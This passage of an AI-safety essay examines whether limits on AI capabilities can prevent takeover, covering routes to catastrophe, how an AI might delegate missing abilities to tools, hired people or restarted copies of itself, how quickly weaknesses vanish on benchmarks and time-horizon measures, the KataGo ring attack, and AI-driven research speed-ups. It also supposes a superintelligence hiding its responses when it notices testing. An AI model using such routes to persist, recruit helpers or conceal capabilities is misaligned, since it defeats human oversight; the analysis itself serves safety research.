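### The arithmetic of a shared step

Suppose there are seven routes to catastrophe, and for each one the developers have found a weakness in the AI that has a 0.9 probability of blocking it. If the seven weaknesses are independent, the chance that they block all seven routes is 0.9^7, or about 0.48. Now suppose all seven routes require the same step, and there is a 0.9 probability that the AI can't take it. The chance of blocking all seven is then 0.9, even though the developers are no more confident about any single route.

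If each of the seven routes has a 0.9 chance of being blocked and the weaknesses are related, the chance of blocking all seven could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. If the weaknesses are independent, a developer who wanted a 0.9 chance of blocking all seven would need a probability of about 0.985 for each route, and a higher one whenever somebody discovered another route. With twenty independent routes at 0.9 each, the chance of blocking them all falls to about 0.12.

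People who doubt that an AI could take over often reason that a plan with many steps will probably fail. If a plan has ten independent steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time, the whole plan works only about 11 per cent of the time. That is a fair reason to doubt any particular story of an AI takeover. However, if an AI could try seven such plans, and their outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed about 55 per cent of the time. The AI might not get seven tries, because people would react to the first. But an AI that could repair a plan halfway through would succeed more than 11 per cent of the time with each one.

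Anyone who relies on an AI's limits for safety needs to find a step that every dangerous plan requires and the AI can't do, and a long list of things the AI does badly is a poor substitute for such a step.

Keeping to a plan for more than a day, which the one-day system from the first section cannot do, may not be a step that every dangerous plan shares. At the speeds Amodei assumes, the system could do weeks or months of human work in a day. Some plans also only need to be started. A war, an epidemic or a computer program that copies itself can continue after whoever started it has lost interest. Taking lasting control of the world probably does need persistence, but causing ten million deaths might not.

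### Buying, borrowing and delegating

A step that every dangerous plan shares protects people only if the AI has to take it without help. Someone who cannot drive can still take a taxi, and an AI that lacks an ability may be able to get help from software tools, hired people or other AIs. Software tools are often the cheapest. Hired people are slower and more expensive, but they can do things that no program can, such as opening a door or signing a lease. Other AIs may not share its weaknesses. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pooled their work during a cyberattack.

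Delegation is hard because the AI has to know what it lacks, explain the job and judge the result. An AI that knows no chemistry may hire a bad chemist and never find out. Hired people can also ask questions, refuse or call the police, and every extra person makes a secret harder to keep. These difficulties vary greatly depending on the missing ability. For instance, checking whether a key opens an encrypted file takes no skill, even when finding the key is practically impossible.

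A diary would help the one-day system if its only problem were forgetting, but the system also loses track of its purpose, so on the second morning it might read the diary and ignore it. Starting a fresh copy every morning would avoid this, since each copy would be on its first day. If the system had access to ordinary scheduling software, it could use that to start each new copy and pass on the previous one's notes. The plan would then depend on the quality of the notes.

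Suppose the notes have a 95 per cent chance of carrying the plan over to the next morning. A thirty-day plan needs 29 handovers, so it would stay on course to the end about 23 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance at each handover, that figure would rise to about 75 per cent. Several teams of copies could also pursue the same plan separately, so it would matter less if one team went astray.

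A patient person could also make up for a system's inability to remember a plan overnight. The system could use a single day to persuade someone to remind it of the plan every morning. Or someone with a plan of their own might use the system for its programming skill and keep track of the plan themselves. The system's own goals would then hardly matter, and its poor memory would give no protection against the person using it.

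Defenders can use substitutes too. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy Lee points out that anyone can avoid being humiliated by a chess program by running a copy of it and following its advice. He expects rival companies to match any leading AI within months, so an AI that turned against people would face people advised by the second-best AI. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power fails if the AIs share goals with one another but not with us. Lee thinks people will be able to copy leading models and give them different goals. He may be right, but this defence depends on the AIs' goals, which relying on limits was supposed to make irrelevant.

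### Laboratories, factories and human labour

An AI in a data centre may be able to write excellent software without help, but it cannot pick up a test tube or replace a fuse. Physical tasks are therefore the most promising candidates for a step that every dangerous plan requires and the AI cannot do alone.

| Step | A plan that needs it | A plan that avoids it | A possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
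| Laboratory work | inventing a new weapon | taking control of computer networks | paid researchers |
| Factories | building an army of drones | seizing weapons that already exist | companies that take orders |
| Robots | running power stations without people | ruling through people | human workers |
| Human labour | keeping computers running for decades | a single act of destruction | robots, once they are good enough |

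None of these steps is part of every plan. A broader step, such as having some effect on the physical world, would be part of every plan, but an AI can do it in many ways, such as emailing a person who then carries out the physical task. Defining a step more narrowly makes it harder to replace but lets more plans avoid it.

Even so, physical work could slow an AI down a great deal. Lee was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Their "best wild guess" is that it would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee answers with the book's own point that engineers grow modern AIs through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can predict in detail how they will behave. Lee thinks nobody can predict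 living things, wars or elections in detail either, so even a very clever planner eventually has to try its ideas in the real world, which is slow and often goes wrong.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports how Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this objection. They expect a superintelligence to rely on computer simulations and to learn far more than people do from existing data. It would design its technology with wide margins, so that it worked despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could bring very large speed-ups, but he doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like a self-copying microscopic factory, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans.

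Experience with existing systems gives Lee some support. OpenAI says that AI's progress has been most visible in fields such as mathematics, where people can check ideas without physical experiments, and that most advances in biology depend on laboratory work. But when OpenAI had GPT-5 propose changes to a standard laboratory procedure and learn from the results over several rounds, the model improved the procedure.

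*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents can decide which experiment to run next. It used 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave the agents what the scientists had known at the time, and graded each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step. The test comes from a company that works in this field, and it grades the agents against what one laboratory decided, although another choice might sometimes have been just as good. The most important finding for safety is that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. If one sentence of advice can make up for the missing ability, an AI would need very little help from a hired expert.

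Lee's argument about slow experiments is stronger evidence that an AI would need time than that it would fail. The delay would give people a chance to notice the plan, but an undetected AI could wait for the results. The argument also matters less for plans that use only existing technology. Lee answers those separately, by arguing that intelligence does not bring power by itself. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained much political power, because governments controlled the money and the factories. Neither man was trying to take over, however, so their example is weaker evidence about an AI that was.

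The dependence of machines on human labour looks more promising. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, concludes that it would be hard for AI to cause human extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he found four requirements that every extinction plan would share. The AI would have to have extinction as its goal, control the means of killing, get people to help while it stayed hidden, and keep operating after society had collapsed. The first concerns motive, and the second could be met in many ways. Any plan in which the AI outlasts us must meet the fourth, since somebody has to mine the fuel, repair the power lines and make the chips.

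Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI already in control would not have to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or give a small group a false reason to make weapons. If people could never regain control, it could also take as long as it liked to build robots to replace them. On this view, the AI's dependence on human labour delays extinction but does not prevent a takeover.

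An AI might also not care whether it survives. An AI that needs electricity next year would be foolish to kill the people who run the power stations, but it could still do so. Dependence on human labour gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, but how much that reason matters, if at all, depends on what the AI wants. This makes the dependence hard to use in an argument that is supposed to work whatever the AI wants.

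### A trial with beginners

The best evidence on whether hands-on work holds people back comes from a randomised trial. By early 2025, AI systems were doing very well on written tests of biology. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was not clear whether such a model would let a beginner do anything new in a real laboratory.

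For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants worked with a harmless one. They had to choose their own materials and received no help from staff beyond safety training.

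The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, although the gap could plausibly be due to chance. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest handicap and a large benefit.

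The trial was largely inconclusive because so few people finished. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real process harder than the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn from video than from text.

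Practical skill was less clearly the bottleneck than the results first suggested. In the AI group, 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials for one of the tasks but only 12 completed it, so most seemed to have failed at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate among those who could have succeeded from 21 to 41 per cent. Some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway, but bad advice from the models was at least part of the problem.

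Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial might find a larger benefit, but nobody has published a comparable trial with newer models. The original result is therefore weak evidence about what a beginner could do with today's systems. It is also weak evidence about an AI that could choose its helpers, because such an AI would have no reason to choose beginners.

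### Plans that nobody can list

All the routes discussed so far are ones that people have thought of. They do not include the "superhuman strategies" that worry Carlsmith, which people might fail to foresee or recognise. Someone monitoring an AI can cope with a strategy that nobody predicted, as long as it looks suspicious once it begins. Relying on a missing ability is meant to provide safety without monitoring, so there is no second chance to catch an unforeseen plan that works without that ability.

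Yudkowsky has argued for years that nearly every real situation offers too many options to list, as with the machine that sabotages its opponent to win at noughts and crosses. Kraus recounts that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares a war against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. An officer in that regiment might have felt safe moving his men at night, because every method of aiming he knew required light. He could not have known about thermal cameras, and a longer list of the weapons of 1825 would not have helped him.

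But the officer could have been sure that any enemy, however advanced, would need supplies. Some physical requirements are equally certain because they follow from how the world works, not from a list of plans. Nobody has to examine every design for a perpetual-motion machine to know that none of them will work, since each would have to produce energy from nothing. Similarly, an AI has to run on a physical machine that needs power, and it can't hurt anyone until something it does has a physical effect. Requirements of quantity can be just as firm. For example, Vermeer considered a plan to overheat the planet with industrial gases and, according to ConsumerAffairs, estimated that it would take a few hundred megatons. An industry large enough to produce that much would be hard to hide.

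This answers Yudkowsky's point in principle, but the requirements people can be most certain of are often easy to meet. Every AI needs chips and electricity, for example, and both are widely available. Knowing the quantities a plan needs is most useful for ruling out plans that require building everything from scratch. It is less useful when the weapons already exist or when the harm spreads by itself, as a disease does.

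The need for human labour is harder to get round, and people can check whether it still holds without guessing what an AI might be planning. They can look at the jobs in the mines, power stations and chip factories that keep computers running, and see which ones machines could already do. While essential jobs still need people, an AI that wants to keep running cannot begin by killing everyone. It could still try to take control and keep those people working.

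## How long weaknesses last

A limit on an AI's capabilities protects people only if it lasts, or if the AI's developers would notice it disappearing in time to act. Nobody can know in advance how long a limit on a future system will last, but there is a record of what past AI systems could not do and how soon later ones could. Most of that record is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on a weakness, although one flaw in a Go program remained after several serious attempts to fix it.

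### Benchmarks that stopped being hard

Researchers measure many weaknesses with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a computer can mark. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-2 from puzzles that people can solve and AI systems at first could not. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games that come without instructions, and humans can solve all of these games. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems.

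| Benchmark | Best early score | Best later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | below 10% (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |

Google announced the later ARC-AGI-2 score for its model Gemini 3 Deep Think. The ARC Prize Foundation published both ARC-AGI-3 scores, the second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The technology news site QbitAI reported Astra's FrontierMath score.

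The two FrontierMath scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent on the original test, where the best AI scored about 5 per cent.

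The ARC-AGI-3 result depends on the software around the model. The score measures how efficiently an AI completes the games compared with people, and 100 per cent means beating every game as efficiently as people do. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which is the fair comparison with the score from March. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. A better way of keeping notes therefore removed nearly all of Astra's remaining shortfall, much as a diary might help the one-day system.

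An AI can score high on a benchmark without being able to do the work the benchmark resembles. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models beat humans on a test of reading comprehension by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. Benchmarks also over-represent problems with checkable answers. Developers can train a model on such problems by reinforcement learning, which means letting it try many times and rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around 2024, when models trained this way appeared, but warns that the same may not be true for tasks whose answers are harder to check.

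The three benchmarks are therefore good evidence about weaknesses that people can write a computer-marked test for. Such weaknesses may last about a year.

### From a day's work to six months' work

Real models have a limit roughly like that of the one-day system, which cannot keep a plan on course for longer than a day. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon that METR now publishes. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

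A year later, the longest horizon was roughly 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Suppose a dangerous plan takes 1,000 hours of skilled work, or about six months for one person working full time. Going from 16 hours to 1,000 takes about six doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the recent doubling time as four months. On that trend, models would reach a 1,000-hour horizon two years after Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2028.

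The date depends on the doubling time, and estimates of that vary. METR's update of January 2026 put it at 89 days for models released since 2024, and the essay *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 3.5 months. The writer Dror Poleg reports two of METR's fitted values, about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023. A stricter standard of success lowers the starting point. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon off METR's chart as 4 hours, and starting from 4 hours adds two doublings. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends at 50 and 80 per cent as very similar, so the same doubling times can be used for both.

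| Doubling time | Years to 1,000 hours at 50% success | Years to 1,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3.5 months | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 188 days | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 7 months | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Errors in the starting point matter less than one might expect. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, models would reach the 1,000-hour task 31 months after Opus 4.6 if the low end is correct, and 16 months after it if the high end is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift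 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months.

AI would pass the one-day system's limit before the 1,000-hour date. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a system that stays on course for one calendar day does 120 hours of human work. From a horizon of 16 hours, that is about three doublings away, or one year at the recent pace. This conversion is rough, because METR intends the horizon to measure task difficulty, and a model may fail a long task for reasons other than losing track. But METR excludes tasks that split easily into pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex program, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone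 who remembers the earlier ones.

A model with a 16-hour horizon may also succeed at some longer plans. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time at 4 hours and 50 per cent at 16 hours, its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, halving each time the length doubles. If that trend continued, its chance of success at 1,000 hours would be about 1.6 per cent, and at least one of a hundred independent attempts would succeed about 80 per cent of the time. But real attempts are not independent. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model failed about a third every time, succeeded every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. No one has tested the curve anywhere near 1,000 hours, either. Still, a horizon is a poor basis for ruling out a plan that an AI could easily try many times.

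### Reasons to doubt the extrapolation

Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth in horizons therefore took little improvement in AI ability. Above 30 minutes, difficulty did rise almost steadily, which gives the extrapolation some support, though only over the range of the tasks tested.

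METR's tasks also leave out much of what would make a real plan hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had already acknowledged. A computer marks every task, no task involves dealing with another agent, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few punish a single mistake. A secret attempt to take power would differ in all these ways, with opponents, limited money and computing power, and mistakes that could expose the whole plan. The horizon for that kind of work is probably much shorter than 16 hours, but nobody has measured it.

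Naam has the best data on how large such a gap can be. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at tasks from the companies' own work. By his reading, the models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on outside programmers, and an employee who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Sixteen minutes of that employee's time may therefore correspond to more than two hours on METR's scale.

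If 16 minutes is the right starting point, a 1,000-hour task is about 12 doublings away, which would take four years at four months per doubling. Naam thinks it would take longer, because the figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in forecasts based on METR's chart. But a few months at one company is a short record, and the mix of tasks may change as employees hand over harder work.

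METR has since tried to test less tidy work. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, progress on some abilities is still exponential, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments.

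Poor judgement may therefore last longer than the weaknesses that benchmarks measure. It would also be a more useful limit for safety, because someone trying to take power would have to make many decisions that nobody can mark. But one set of results doesn't show how fast judgement is changing, and forecasters have made large errors in both directions. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast from 2025, overestimates by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that AI can now do. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that the software engineering forecasts she made in January 2026 for the whole year already seemed much too conservative to her by February.

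### The Go flaw that survived repair

The strongest evidence that a weakness can last comes from KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training this attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and repeated the training. The new attacker, which amateurs can beat, captured large ring-shaped groups of KataGo's stones. This attack also worked when KataGo searched far ahead.

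KataGo's developers began their own repair in December 2022. The program learns by playing against itself, and they started a small share of its practice games, 0.08 per cent at first, from hand-written positions that contained rings. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, so Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against it and against two defences of their own.

| Defence | Newly trained attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo searched per move |
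|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2023, practised on rings | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo of December 2023, with more practice | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo of May 2024, also practised on newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 81% | 512 |
| The same version with a deeper search | 42% | 65,536 |

The 47 per cent result comes from Wang and colleagues. Besides the ring attacks, Tseng and colleagues found an unrelated trick that beat the December 2023 version of KataGo, searching 512 positions, in 91 per cent of games. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from doing so.

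In the nine-round defence, KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other. KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the attacker and learned to beat every earlier version of it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing power, then won 81 per cent of games, again with a ring. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design, in case the old design was the cause, but ring attacks beat the new network too.

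The flaw therefore survived at least 17 months of deliberate repair, longer than any of the three benchmark weaknesses took to shrink. KataGo was already far better than any human during that time. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against itself rarely sees the positions it misjudges, so becoming stronger in ordinary games does not correct the mistake. The repairs helped somewhat, since attacks took more computing power and won less often against a deep search. The newest version of KataGo tested in these studies dates from May 2024, so the results do not show whether current Go programs still have the flaw.

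### What the attackers had

The researchers relied on a frozen copy of KataGo and on as many practice games against it as they could run. Their attacker began with random moves and lost almost every game. It improved by practising against early, weak versions that the KataGo project had published, then against stronger ones that searched further ahead. KataGo's training took the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one graphics processor, so even 14 per cent of that is around 2,000 days.

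The developers of a superintelligence would normally keep a copy of it, along with earlier versions, so they could run it in isolation and search for flaws before they released it. People opposing an AI that somebody else had built would not have this option. The developers would not have it either if the AI had kept learning or had retrained itself since they saved their copy.

Practice games against a superintelligence would be much harder to arrange than practice games against the Go program KataGo. A simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, because the rules fully describe it. But nobody can simulate a conflict between an AI and the rest of the world well enough to trust that a trick that worked in the simulation would work in reality. KataGo also can't tell practice from a real match and gains nothing by losing on purpose, while a superintelligence that noticed the practice could hide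 how it would respond later.

After KataGo's repair, the original attacker went from winning 97 per cent of its games to winning none. The ring flaw was still there, but exploiting it required a variant of the attack that the researchers found only through more training against the repaired version. A defender who meets an AI system only once is in the original attacker's position, so safety depends on whether the defender's trick still works, even if the underlying flaw remains.

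In the defenders' favour, the ring attack also worked against other Go programs, so people might find a flaw in a weaker system that a stronger one shares. But their safety would then depend entirely on a method they had never tried on the stronger system.

### Why developers repair weaknesses

AI developers sell ability, so they have a reason to repair any weakness that customers notice. The limit of the one-day system would be among the first they repaired, because a company would pay more for a system that could finish a month-long project. The ring flaw hardly affects people who use KataGo to study ordinary games, so KataGo's developers devoted well under 1 per cent of the program's practice to repairing it, while researchers who cared mainly about the flaw devoted 18 per cent.

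It is hard to know that an AI has a weakness and also count on that weakness lasting. To know that an AI lacks an ability, people need a good test for it. If a computer can mark that test, developers can also train on it, and once it is published they all know what to work on. A weakness that nobody can measure may last longer, but nobody can be sure it is there. Keeping the test secret would help somewhat, though developers can still write similar problems.

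Commercial pressure persists even when a company's leaders worry about speed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that his company, Anthropic, was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed details about the causes of the speed-up from METR's public report, partly because they were commercially sensitive and partly because they might help others go faster. Both reasons hold only if competitors would use the information.

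### AI research done by AI

Developers increasingly use AI to fix weaknesses in their models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains the worry about recursive self-improvement. If AI does a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and speeds up development of the one after it.

METR based its findings on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that using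 AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Human researchers still ran the process and mostly used AI as an assistant.

If time horizons also began growing twice as fast, doubling every two months, the six doublings needed to reach 1,000-hour tasks would take one year. Smaller changes also matter. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, all six would take about 19 months, compared with about 31 months if each took 10 per cent longer.

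METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this very little weight because employees answered quickly and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

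The result surprised people who had expected less. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Experiments on single research problems have given more modest results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1 per cent cost very roughly $2,500 in labour. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on one of the later records. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the AI's ideas usable in principle, though many were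 unoriginal. The test probably understates what AI now adds to research, because these models are older than the internal ones METR studied at Anthropic and few easy improvements remained.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Even a large supply of artificial researchers might not speed up progress much if they had to wait for computers to run their experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing computing power, for example by designing experiments that need less of it. If σ is below 1, each input is of little use without the other.

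A common formula for research output *F*, with computing power *K* and research labour *L* given equal weight, is

*F* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, *F* is the square root of *K* times *L*. Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, so *F* is also 1. AI then multiplies research labour while computing power stays the same.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
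|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, output never doubles, however many researchers are added, but if σ is 2, it can grow without limit. The argument therefore depends on the value of σ, which has to be estimated.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, a measure of how easily computing power can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards computing power, and the size of that shift indicates σ. The estimate was 2.58, which would mean computing power is not much of a bottleneck.

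Another version of the estimate accounts for the growing size of AI models. It assumes that researchers can learn what they need only from experiments close to the size of the newest model. Research then depends on the number of such experiments a company can run, and each one becomes more expensive as models grow. This version puts σ at −0.10. The equation behind the estimate does not allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

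Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and both use only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The companies did not publish how much computing power they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it automatically makes the number of large experiments constant. Some wages are also estimates based on job advertisements. The second version would also be too pessimistic if AI were better than people at predicting how a large model will behave from tests on small ones.

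If AI can do only some research tasks, the remaining tasks can also become a bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In his model, research consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.61), and people do the tasks that AI cannot. His formula implies that if AI could do half the tasks, research capacity could rise at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If AI could do 90 per cent, the maximum would be about 370-fold.

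Tadepalli asks when progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers. AI would have to take over new research tasks quickly enough, and the computing power needed to run it would have to fall quickly enough for a fixed stock of computers to cover all the tasks it has taken over. He measures each kind of progress as a return, and both returns have to exceed 1. A return above 1 means that doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles what that kind of progress contributes. He estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for reducing the computing power needed, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for the second. When he varied the uncertain inputs at random, progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations.

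Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so that figure is not an estimate of the chance that computing power will prevent a runaway acceleration. If Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, the chance of continuing acceleration is much lower than 49 per cent.

According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. The speed-up it measured does not show whether there is a bottleneck either. Progress about twice as fast is close to the maximum in the example above when σ is 0.5, but it would also be expected early in a much larger acceleration.

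The dispute has limited bearing on how long weaknesses last. Scarce computing power might keep progress from accelerating, but time horizons grew from minutes to hours before AI did much research, and companies keep buying more computers. The two-year estimate for the 1,000-hour task assumes only that the recent pace continues. A bottleneck would have to slow progress far below that pace to make a weakness last for decades.

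### How much warning a margin gives

A short-lived limit can meet the durability condition if developers stop in time. Suppose they believe a system becomes dangerous at a horizon of 1,000 hours and decide to stop at 250. The horizon would have to double twice to reach the dangerous level, which would take eight months at the recent pace, or four months if progress became twice as fast. METR says one of its evaluations usually takes at least one to two weeks. In two weeks, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by less than 10 per cent. The tests are therefore quick enough, provided they can still measure horizons that long.

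Delays before testing could use up much more of the margin. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and its researchers were already using such models in their work. If a new model lacked the limit, the developer would have been using it for months before anyone who tests only public models found out. A developer that relies on the limit would have to test each new model before using it internally, and be willing to leave it unused if the limit was gone.

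## How developers argue that a system cannot do something

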